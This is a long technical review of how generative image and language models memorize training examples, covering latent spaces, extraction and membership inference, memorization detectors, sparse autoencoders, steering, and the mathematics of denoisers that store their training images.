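# What the latent spaces of generative image and language models reveal about stored training examples

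## What a latent space is and what it means for an example to be stored

A generative model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of images or text to produce new images or text. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with freely downloadable weights, learned from captioned pictures that automated programs had gathered from the web, and large language models learn from text in much the same way. Most of their output matches no particular training example, but occasionally a model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel or a news article nearly word for word. Researchers have been trying to work out in what form the model stores such an example and whether the example has a definite location in the model.

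A network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. Activations vanish when the run ends, so only the weights can carry a lasting trace of a training example. A latent space is a space of activations. A layer with 500 units produces a list of 500 numbers, or vector, for each input, and each vector is a point in a 500-dimensional space. Strictly, the term refers to the narrowest layer of a network, as Schaerf (2025) explains in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, but many people now use it for any layer. It therefore helps to check which vectors a claim about "the" latent space concerns.

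### What is latent in each kind of model

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which squeezes an image through a narrow layer, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from what got through. The vector in the narrow layer is the image's code. In the variational autoencoder, which Pauline, Höppe and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces*, describe as a forerunner of diffusion models, the encoder gives each image $x$ a small cloud of possible codes, $q(z \mid x)$, and training maximizes

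$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes clouds that differ from a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, so that a code drawn at random from $p(z)$ usually decodes to a plausible image.

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random vector into an image, and the latent space is the space of these input vectors. The generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Because a GAN has no encoder, it doesn't assign latent vectors to training images, so researchers have to search for a vector whose output resembles a given training image.

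In latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, several things could be called the latent space. One is the compressed image, for instance a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which an autoencoder's decoder later expands into pixels. Another is the text embedding, the set of vectors (one per word or word fragment) that a separate text encoder produces from the prompt. A third is the activations of the denoiser, the network that does the generating. These activations occur in every layer and change at every generation step. Some connections skip past the narrowest layer, so no single layer has to hold all the information about the image.

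A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words). Each token has a vector at each layer, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. So a 200-token passage in a 40-layer model produces 8,000 vectors, and no single one is the code for the whole passage.

Schaerf lists four properties that people tend to expect of a latent space. Every point should give a sensible image, small moves in the space should change the image only slightly, distances should match what people find similar, and the vector should determine most of the output. The codes of autoencoders and GANs largely meet these expectations, but the vectors in a diffusion model mostly do not. For example, when Schaerf used a text embedding midway between those for a dog and an astronomer riding a horse, the model produced the interior of a room.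 Schaerf also generated two images in parallel and copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Some layers carried structure, others content, and others color and surface detail, and the positions of these layers differed between models.

The differences matter even more when asking whether an example is stored. An autoencoder will produce a code for any image, including one it never trained on, so a code from which the decoder can rebuild a picture shows only that someone encoded that picture. The embedding of a person's name contains no pixels, so if a diffusion model generates a particular photograph from that name, the detail must have come from the weights.

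### From noise to image, and from prompt to text

During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed image $x_0$ to make a noisy version, $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. The denoiser learns to predict $\epsilon$. Given $x_t$ and the predicted noise, we can solve this equation for $x_0$, so predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image.

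To generate an image, the system starts from a grid of pure noise and converts the prompt into its embedding $e_p$. Both go into the denoiser, where they meet in the cross-attention layers. There, each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. The better a query matches a key, the more of that token's value flows into that position:

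$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ the stacked queries, keys and values and $d$ the length of a key. In most text-to-image models the prompt influences the denoiser through these layers alone, which is why Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, and others looked there first for traces of memorized images.

The denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $e_\emptyset$, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

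$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\right].$$

With $s = 1$, this is the prediction with the prompt. Hintersdorf and colleagues used $s = 7$, which multiplies the prompt's effect on the prediction by seven. The system removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in. In their experiments, it did this 50 times. The decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

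Text generation uses a simpler loop. The language model takes the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which "time" will probably rank highest. A separate sampling procedure picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. If the procedure always picks the top token, the same prompt always produces the same text. Most procedures involve chance, so a prompt may produce a training passage on one run and something else on the next.

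### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as memorized if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Whether that also makes the model a "copy" in copyright law is a separate dispute. Extraction means getting the model to output such a copy. Memorization happens during training, whether or not anyone later prompts for the example, so the number of extracted examples is only a lower bound on the number memorized.

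Their two examples illustrate the difference between memorizing an image and learning what something looks like. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion returns a slightly grainy version of one particular photograph from its training set, which is memorization. An image generator that draws Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in an English town has learned what Darth Vader looks like, but it had no picture of that scene to copy.

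Researchers distinguish two degrees of copying in images. Verbatim memorization reproduces a whole training image almost pixel for pixel. Template memorization reproduces only the parts that stay the same across several similar training images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) first described template memorization. Its typical case is an online shop's picture of a furnished room that appears in the training data with many different carpets. The model generates the same room every time and varies only the color of the carpet.

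Membership inference is much less demanding than extraction because it only tries to determine whether a given example was in the training set. One common test adds noise to an image and measures how accurately the denoiser predicts that noise, since models tend to make smaller errors on data they trained on. The test needs only a small statistical difference and doesn't reproduce the image. Extraction succeeds far less often. Webster notes that an earlier attack on Stable Diffusion recovered only about 100 images from 350,000 prompts.

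### Three claims about storage

Saying an example is "in" a model can mean that the model can output it, that the model's internal state differs when the example is involved, or that the example is stored in identifiable weights. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A near-exact copy of a training example shows that the model can output that example, at least when the copy is too detailed to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show how the weights produced it.

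Evidence of a difference in internal state comes from measuring activations or predictions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the size of the bracketed difference in the guidance formula and found that it tends to be larger for prompts that lead to memorized images, even at the first step. This makes it useful for detecting memorization. But the measurement doesn't use the training image, and it can't distinguish an image that depends on ten weights from one that depends on ten million.

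Testing whether a copy of a training image is located in particular weights requires switching those weights off and checking whether the copy disappears while the model's other outputs are unaffected. Even if that happens, the weights might hold the image or might only connect that prompt to it. Hintersdorf and colleagues say the neurons they identified trigger the replication, which other parts of the network then carry out. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) later tested for localization separately in the text embeddings, the activations and the weights, because finding it in one would not show whether it exists in the others.

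### How researchers score copies and detectors

Studies usually measure image copying with the copy-detection score SSCD. A network trained to detect copied images turns each of two images into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Most studies count a score above 0.7 as replication. Changes such as a color shift affect this score less than they affect a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

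Comparing a generated image with the training image that has the same caption works poorly for templates. Hintersdorf and colleagues made this comparison and found a median similarity score of 0.83 for verbatim prompts and 0.04 for template prompts. One likely reason is that the copied content often comes from a training image with a different caption, so the comparison uses the wrong original. The labels also differ between studies. Hintersdorf and colleagues called a prompt verbatim if its best score in ten attempts exceeded 0.7 and template otherwise, whereas *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) kept only template prompts that scored above 0.7. The two papers' results for "template memorization" therefore concern largely different prompts.

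For text, researchers typically give the model the beginning of a passage and compare its continuation with the real one, requiring either an exact or a near-exact match. In one example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, GPT-4 continued an article for several paragraphs but wrote "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "its signature yellow cabs". The exact match ends at the missing word "signature", but a near-exact standard would count the passage as a match, as would most readers.

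Detectors, which try to tell memorized prompts from ordinary ones, need other measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen memorized prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stricter measure is the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of memorized prompts a detector flags when its threshold is set so that it flags only 1% of ordinary ones.

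Two detectors can have similar AUCs but catch quite different shares of memorized prompts when few false alarms are allowed. Wen and colleagues tested detectors on 500 memorized prompts and 2,000 others. Their own detector, which uses one image and one denoising step, reached an AUC of 0.960. An older method, which generates 32 images per prompt and checks how alike they are, reached 0.940. With about 20 false alarms allowed, the new detector caught 76% of the memorized prompts and the older method caught 53%.

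A 1% false positive rate still produces many false alarms when memorization is rare. The earlier attack used 350,000 prompts and had roughly 100 recoverable images. On those prompts, a detector of this quality would find 76 real cases and raise about 3,500 false alarms. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is also somewhat unstable in small tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) used 500 ordinary prompts, so the threshold depends on just five of them, and its true positive rates varied more between random seeds than its AUC did. Cutoffs also differ between papers, and *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) allows 3% false positives.

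### The 500 prompts behind most image studies

Nearly all of this work on images uses one set of prompts for one model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, derived from Webster's work. He took the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images in the model's training data, ran the denoiser once on pure noise with each caption, and measured how much it changed the noise. After this single step, a memorized caption can already produce a recognizable picture instead of the blur that ordinary captions produce. He then checked the candidates with the largest changes against the training set.

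Webster's paper lists 153 cases for the first version of Stable Diffusion: 71 exact copies, 37 exact copies of an image that belonged to another caption, and 45 templates. Wen and colleagues used the familiar set of 500 prompts, which they collected with Webster's tool, according to Hintersdorf and colleagues. In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) put Webster's set at 345. Some of the gap may come from different captions that lead to the same picture. The originals are also disappearing from the web, so *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) could use only the 430 prompts whose target images were still publicly available.

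How the prompts were chosen is a bigger worry than how many there are. Webster selected captions that change the noise strongly in one step, and the detector of Wen and colleagues measures something very similar. His search would probably have missed a memorized image that emerges only gradually, and the detectors might miss it too, so accuracies near 0.99 on these prompts may well overstate how well the detectors work. Hong and colleagues built a larger set, with 3,000 prompts for the first version of Stable Diffusion and 1,500 for the second, by searching for new prompts and looking for the resulting images on the web. They used the score of Wen and colleagues to guide their search, so it shares the bias.

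Stable Diffusion v1.4 is also old. It dates from 2022, and almost a third of the two billion images in its training data were near duplicates. For version 2, whose developers removed many duplicates before training, Webster's table lists only 4 exact copies and 21 templates. Kowalczuk and colleagues say that v1.4 is still the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts. That seems too strong given the larger collection by Hong and colleagues, but recent work does still rely on the 500 prompts, as *Broken Memories* (2026) does. To study the newer SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* had to create the memorization by fine-tuning the model on 51 of Webster's image-caption pairs, and copies planted this way may not behave like those left by ordinary training. The denoiser in v1.4 is also a U-Net, a convolutional network with the skip connections described above, whereas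 Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers, so a neuron that matters in a particular layer of v1.4 may have no counterpart in them.

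## How concepts are represented: probing, steering and sparse autoencoders

Most of what a generative model learns is general. For example, a model that can put a smile on any face has learned something about smiles that isn't specific to any one photograph. Researchers usually look for such a concept as a direction in activation space. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation vector lies along that direction. Probing, steering and sparse autoencoders could in principle also find a memorized example, but they all favor properties that many inputs share.

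### Reading a concept off with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activation as input and predicts some property of whatever the model is processing. Suppose we want to know whether a language model registers that a name belongs to a basketball player. We run the model on thousands of names, save the activation vector $h$ at the last token of each, and label the names ourselves. Then we fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

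$$P(\text{basketball player} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for the players and low for everyone else. If the probe also works on new names, the property is readable from $h$, and $w$ is its direction. The language model itself doesn't change at any point.

A linear transformation of a word's activation can recover many properties, including the word's part of speech and, if it is a pronoun, the noun it refers to. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount these results from a decade of such work.

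The usual objection to probes is that they show only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it. An activation contains thousands of numbers, some of them by-products that later layers ignore. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the label, such as typically American names. Similarly, a probe that separates memorized prompts from ordinary ones might be detecting unusual wording. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

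### Steering: adding a direction to change the output

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is easiest in a GAN, because one vector determines the whole image. In StyleGAN, a widely used GAN for faces, that vector typically has about 512 numbers. Schaerf imagines a direction with color pictures on one side and black-and-white pictures on the other. Moving a black-and-white picture's vector toward the color side would give almost the same picture in color.

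Diffusion models have no single vector of this kind, but Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that the narrowest layer of the U-Net can play a similar role. They named its activations h-space. Each denoising step combines an estimate of the clean image, $P_t$, with a term $D_t$ that points back towards the current noisy image. Kwon and colleagues add a change $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activation $h_t$ when computing the first part and leave the second alone:

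$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

To edit a real photograph, the system first runs the deterministic version of the generation process backwards to find noise that would regenerate the photograph. It then runs the process forwards with the change in place. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the change applies only during the steps that determine the high-level content.

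Kwon and colleagues report that a given change has much the same effect on different images and at different steps, and that changes scale and add up roughly linearly. Each of their models covered a narrow range of pictures, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms, which probably made consistent directions easier to find. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows the same kind of arithmetic with a vector that adds a smile. It also finds that treating $P_t$ and $D_t$ asymmetrically strengthens the edits but isn't necessary.

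According to that paper, h-space determines most of the high-level content but doesn't completely specify the image, because the skip connections bypass it. This hardly matters for editing a smile, since a good edit should leave the rest of the face alone. But a memorized photograph includes every detail of the background, so a bottleneck vector is unlikely to contain all of it. Memorized images are also hard to steer.

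### Fitting more concepts than dimensions

If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer with 512 units could represent only 512 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models get around this limit by letting directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three concepts in a two-dimensional activation, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (0,\,1),\qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right),\qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right).$$

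The inner product of any two is $-0.5$. If the concepts are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the activation is $h = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + x_3d_3$. Reading off the first concept with an inner product gives

$$d_1\cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3,$$

so the other two concepts interfere with it. Setting negative readings to zero removes some of the interference:

| True strengths | Inner products | After setting negatives to zero |
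|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, −0.35, −0.35) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0) | (0.45, 0.15, −0.6) | (0.45, 0.15, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

In this example, the sparse autoencoder recovers a concept's strength exactly when that concept is active alone. It underestimates both strengths when two concepts are active, and misses two of the concepts when three are active. The three-concept case comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A better way of reading the vector wouldn't recover the three strengths, because strengths of (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce exactly the same activation.

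The interference is much milder in large layers. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an inner product of around 0.04 in magnitude, so many can coexist if few are active at once. Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified sparse autoencoder recovers the true concepts when they are so rare that two almost never occur together, but not in general. A memorized passage would rarely satisfy that condition, because even if it had its own direction, the directions for its language, topic and grammar would be active too.

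### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this overlap without anyone naming the concepts in advance. Researchers run a finished model on a large amount of text or many prompts, save the activations from one layer, and train a separate small network on them. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, with $h$ for the activation, the encoder and decoder are

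$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(h) + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and the basic version minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(h)\|_1.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $f(h)$ has many more entries than $h$. Each entry is called a feature, and its direction is the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $f(h)$ to zero. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

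The features come without labels. A common way to label them is to show a language model the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, ask what they have in common, and check whether the answer predicts where else the feature fires. Peng and colleagues give the example of a "Byzantine Empire" feature that fires on English, French and Spanish sentences that share only their subject, as we would expect of a general concept.

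Such labels describe when a feature is active, so the earlier objection that the model may not use readable information applies here too. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested this by ablation. Using only the weights, they picked features that seemed to promote a coherent group of words, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models. They then set one such feature to zero on a prompt where it fired and compared the result with removing an equally large feature that promoted no such group. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the chosen feature changed the score of its associated word more. This shows that these features affect the output, but it doesn't validate the labels on the rest.

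Sparse autoencoders do poorly when researchers already know what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which a classifier using sparse features did no better than one using the raw activations. In another comparison, prompting and fine-tuning both beat sparse features at steering. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified. If so, they might help an auditor look for unexpected kinds of memorization, but a probe or a direct intervention may be better for studying a passage whose text is already known.

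### Sparse features in image models

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates an image in one to four steps. They decomposed the updates that four of the blocks through which the prompt enters make at each position of a 16 × 16 grid. From 1.5 million prompts they collected 384 million vectors per block. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features each, with 160 active at any position. Because each position has its own sparse code, they could add a feature to one part of a picture and leave the rest alone.

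In the main test, researchers generated two images from the same noise with nearly the same prompt, such as a cute little pig and a cute little bunny. They located the animals with a segmentation program, subtracted some of the bunny's features and added some of the pig's. For a given amount of change to the picture, sparse features brought it closer to the new prompt than individual neurons or raw activations did. This held for eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture instead. But each category had only 20 to 47 examples, and copying the raw activations was also highly effective, so the main advantage of sparse features is finer control.

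The blocks specialized, with one most useful for objects and details and another for color, material, background and style. The bottleneck block had little effect, which is surprising given how much Kwon and colleagues achieved there. Kwon and colleagues' models had a different design and no text prompt, so the best place to steer probably varies between models, as the positions of Schaerf's structure and content layers did.

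The dictionaries also worked on four-step generation and on the ordinary multi-step SDXL without retraining. Later work extended the approach to whole generation runs. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes dictionaries that pool activations from all denoising steps, including some that take the step number into account. It also describes others that use concept labels to concentrate each concept in fewer features.

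None of this was a search for memorized images, and the training prompts would have made one difficult. Surkov and colleagues took the prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions. Stable Diffusion usually produces memorized images in response to their original web captions, which machine-written captions would seldom match.

### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question of storage in language models. It describes a search for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and prompted two Gemma 2 models to fill in attributes of each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of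 them wrong, and discarded the names in between.

They then ran existing sparse autoencoders on the activation at the last token of each name. To find features for known names, they calculated how often each feature fired on known names minus how often it fired on unknown ones, and they did the reverse to find features for unknown names. They ranked features by their worst result across the four categories, so that a feature for famous basketball players alone would score badly, and excluded any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. One known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features fired more often and the known-name features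 less often, as expected.

Steering with these features changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model, 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time, on the grounds that it lacked the information. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction. In individual examples, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, and strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

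Part of the mechanism involves certain attention heads in later layers, which retrieve a fact about a name by attending to its last token. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

Ferrando and colleagues steered strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, so they ran the same test with ten random features for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the same distinction appeared in Llama with a separately trained set of autoencoders, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dictionary.

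These features fall between a concept and a stored fact. Like a concept, each applies to thousands of names across unrelated categories, but which names activate it depends on what the model learned about each of them in training. The feature contains none of those facts. Strengthening it for Wilson Brown makes the model invent a birth date, because it has no true one to retrieve. When the feature is active, the model probably has something stored about the name, but the feature doesn't reveal what or where. The feature also can't show whether a name was in the training data, since a name may occur there without the model learning two facts about it.

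### Different runs find different features

Training a sparse autoencoder twice can give different dictionaries of features, which suggests that it doesn't simply find the concepts a model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Features that fired less often were less likely to appear in other runs. Some unshared features still had convincing labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a sensible label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear.

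A larger study suggests that much of this instability is less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most of the features that almost never reappeared responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed. Together, the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, although each run divided those regions along different, arbitrary directions.

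The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to that of the full version, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without its individual features being reproducible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

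### Has anyone found a feature for a single training example?

No one appears to have reported a sparse feature tied to a single training example, although toy models can store whole examples as directions. The closest work finds features shared by groups of examples. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) studies reward models, which learn to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. It divides the pairs into four regions according to how the model memorized them and trains a sparse autoencoder to find features typical of each region. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) uses sparse features to reduce how much memorized text a language model reproduces, but these features also capture general attributes of the input.

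This absence is weak evidence that models have no such directions, because the method is poorly suited to finding them. If a 200-token passage occurs 100 times in an autoencoder's 500 million training tokens, a feature for that passage alone would fire on 0.004% of tokens. The unstable features in the GPT-2 study fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, 45 times as often. An autoencoder gains little from dedicating a feature to something so rare, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that it may do better by covering a common, continuously varying property with many overlapping features. If the passage never occurs in the autoencoder's training data, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn a dedicated feature, even if the language model can recite the passage perfectly.

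## Mathematical theory: when a denoiser must store its training data

Theorists derive from the training objective what a network that minimized it would look like, whereas researchers use sparse autoencoders to examine what a finished model has learned. For a diffusion model trained on a finite set of images, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss can only reproduce that set. Real diffusion models mostly produce new images, so their training must usually stop short of this solution. Theorists try to explain why, and to work out what the weights would look like if a network did reach it.

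### The denoiser with the lowest possible loss

The formulas are simplest if we write a noisy image as $y = x + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. (Dividing the earlier $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives this form, with $\sigma^2 = (1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$.) Any of the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ could have produced a given $y$, some more plausibly than others. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by plausibility:

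$$D_\sigma(y) = \sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1. The formula simplifies to $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 1$, an input of 0.3 gives 0.29, because either training point could easily have produced it. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the same input gives 0.997, because +1 is now a far likelier source. Generation lowers $\sigma$ step by step, so the output ends up at one of the two points. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes this process as essentially nearest-neighbor retrieval.

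*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) analyzes what happens when a denoiser is repeatedly fed its own output at a fixed $\sigma$. In the two-point example, any $\sigma$ below 1 gives two attractors (points that nearby inputs move toward), one for each training point. Above 1, the only attractor is 0, which is the average of the data and not a training example. With more images, the attractors merge in stages as $\sigma$ grows, first into one per cluster of similar images and eventually into a single attractor near the overall mean.

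Duplicates pull the denoiser's output toward the repeated example. If the training set contains nine copies of +1 and one of −1, an input of −0.3 at $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.66. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the extra copies have little effect, and the same input gives −0.98. Duplicates therefore have most of their influence early in generation, when the noise is high.

Whether a training example has its own attractor also depends on its distance from the other data. López Amado and colleagues consider an example that makes up a small share $\theta$ of the training set, with all the other data at a single point a distance $d$ away. The example keeps its own attractor up to a noise level of about $d/\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}$. Doubling the distance doubles this limit, while having two copies in 50,000 instead of one raises it by only about 3%.

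Evaluating $D_\sigma$ requires every training image, so a network that matched it exactly would have to store all of them in its weights in some form, which the formula doesn't specify. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) points out that the formula also describes trained networks poorly, because it can never generate anything new.

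### Training images as columns of a weight matrix

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, work out the form of storage for a very small denoiser. It has one hidden layer of $p$ units:

$$f(y) = W_2\,[W_1^\top y]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_1$ has as many entries as an image, and each hidden unit computes the inner product of the input with its column. The training objective includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights with strength $\lambda$.

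Suppose there are at least as many hidden units as training images, and every two images have a negative inner product. If the weight decay is weak enough, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss then has a local minimum at

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} r_1x_1 & \cdots & r_nx_n & 0 & \cdots & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad r_i = \sqrt{\frac{\|x_i\|^2 - n\lambda}{\|x_i\|^4 + \sigma^2\|x_i\|^2}}.$$

Each column in use is a scaled training image. For an image of length 1 at $\sigma = 0.2$ without weight decay, the scale factor is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 0.98. If the network receives a slightly noisy version of $x_1$, the first hidden unit has an activation of about 0.98. The other units have negative inner products with the input, so their activations are zero. The decoder multiplies the first activation by $0.98\,x_1$ and outputs about $0.96\,x_1$. Zhang and colleagues call such a code "spiky" and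 later built a detector based on it. For a 1,024-pixel image, the added noise has an expected squared length of about 41, and the network reduces the squared error to 0.04.

This network stores each training image in one column of each of the two matrices. If we set both columns to zero, the network can no longer produce that image, and the other images are unaffected.

A network with far fewer hidden units than images can't give each image its own column. Zhang and colleagues show that if the images form well-separated clusters, there is a local minimum in which each cluster has a block of columns for its main directions of variation. Without weight decay, the block multiplies the input's component along each direction by $s/(s+\sigma^2)$, where $s$ is the average squared size of the cluster's images along that direction. At $\sigma = 0.2$, a direction with $s = 1$ keeps 96% of its component,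 and one with $s = 0.01$ keeps only 20%, because most of the input along it is probably noise. These columns store statistics of the cluster, and removing any single image from the training set would barely change them. The codes are also more balanced, because several units in the block respond at once.

A training set with duplicates can produce both kinds of column in one network. A cluster of copies of one image gets a single column containing that image, and well-sampled clusters get blocks of statistics. The formulas also imply that duplication protects an image from weight decay, because an image of length 1 keeps its column only if its copies make up more than a share $\lambda$ of the training set.

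Zhang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When they trained the network on 5 faces, the columns of $W_1$ were recognizably those faces. When they trained it on 10,000, the columns held general statistics and the network generated new faces. Training reached the memorizing solution with three different optimizers, and changing the random seed mostly reordered the columns. This is useful evidence because the theorem proves only that the local minimum exists, not that training finds it. The 5-face and 10,000-face runs also differed in learning rate, weight decay and number of steps, although they report that moderate changes to such settings make little difference.

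### Can all the training images point away from each other?

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that every pair of training images has a negative inner product. In a plane, at most three vectors can satisfy this, such as the three directions 120 degrees apart in the superposition example. In $d$ dimensions, the limit is $d+1$. The limit is therefore 1,025 for grayscale images of 32 × 32 pixels and 16,385 for Stable Diffusion's compressed images, while Stable Diffusion's training data contains two billion images.

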